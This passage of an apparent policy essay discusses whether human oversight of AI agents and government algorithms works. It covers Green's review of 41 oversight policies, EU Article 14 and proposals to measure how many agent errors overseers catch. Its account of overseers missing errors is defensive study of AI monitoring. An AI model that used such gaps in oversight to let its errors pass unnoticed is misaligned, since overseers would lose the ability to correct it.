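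Awareness alone is a weak safeguard. In the 2025 trial of ChatGPT, wrong recommendations lowered the scores even of doctors trained to evaluate them.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. The policies can then do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem acceptable because a human is nominally in charge. Green would require public agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to democratic review.

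Defenders of human oversight can reply that such evidence counts against particular designs, not oversight in general. People in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment corrected some of the agent's errors, and participants in the Harvard experiments did better when the system changed how it presented advice. Article 14 also places duties on the system's designers, not only on the overseer. But this reply holds only if someone checks that a given design works, and Article 14 does not explicitly require providers to measure how many errors overseers catch.

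Lawmakers could require developers to test people and agents together before relying on human oversight as a safeguard, because people and agents that perform well separately can perform poorly together. A good test would include a group that does the whole job without the agent, tasks whose steps depend on one another, and cases where people refuse the agent's recommendations at different points.

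The strongest objection to measuring what share of errors overseers catch is that it is hard to do in practice. Serious errors are rare in real work, and participants who see many of them in a test become unusually alert, so each person can judge only one or two. Estimating the share to within ten percentage points takes about 100 such judgements, and separate estimates for beginners, experts and tired people would take several times as many. Developers also update their agents often, and their testers may not resemble a customer's staff.

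Grand-Clément and Pauphilet recommend checking how an algorithm performs at different compliance rates before anyone uses it. A developer could do this for an agent without human participants by running the same task many times in a test environment, refusing different steps each time and recording the final state of the work. Tests with people could then concentrate on whether overseers notice serious errors. Organisations could repeat these tests with their own staff by occasionally planting a harmless but clearly wrong request.
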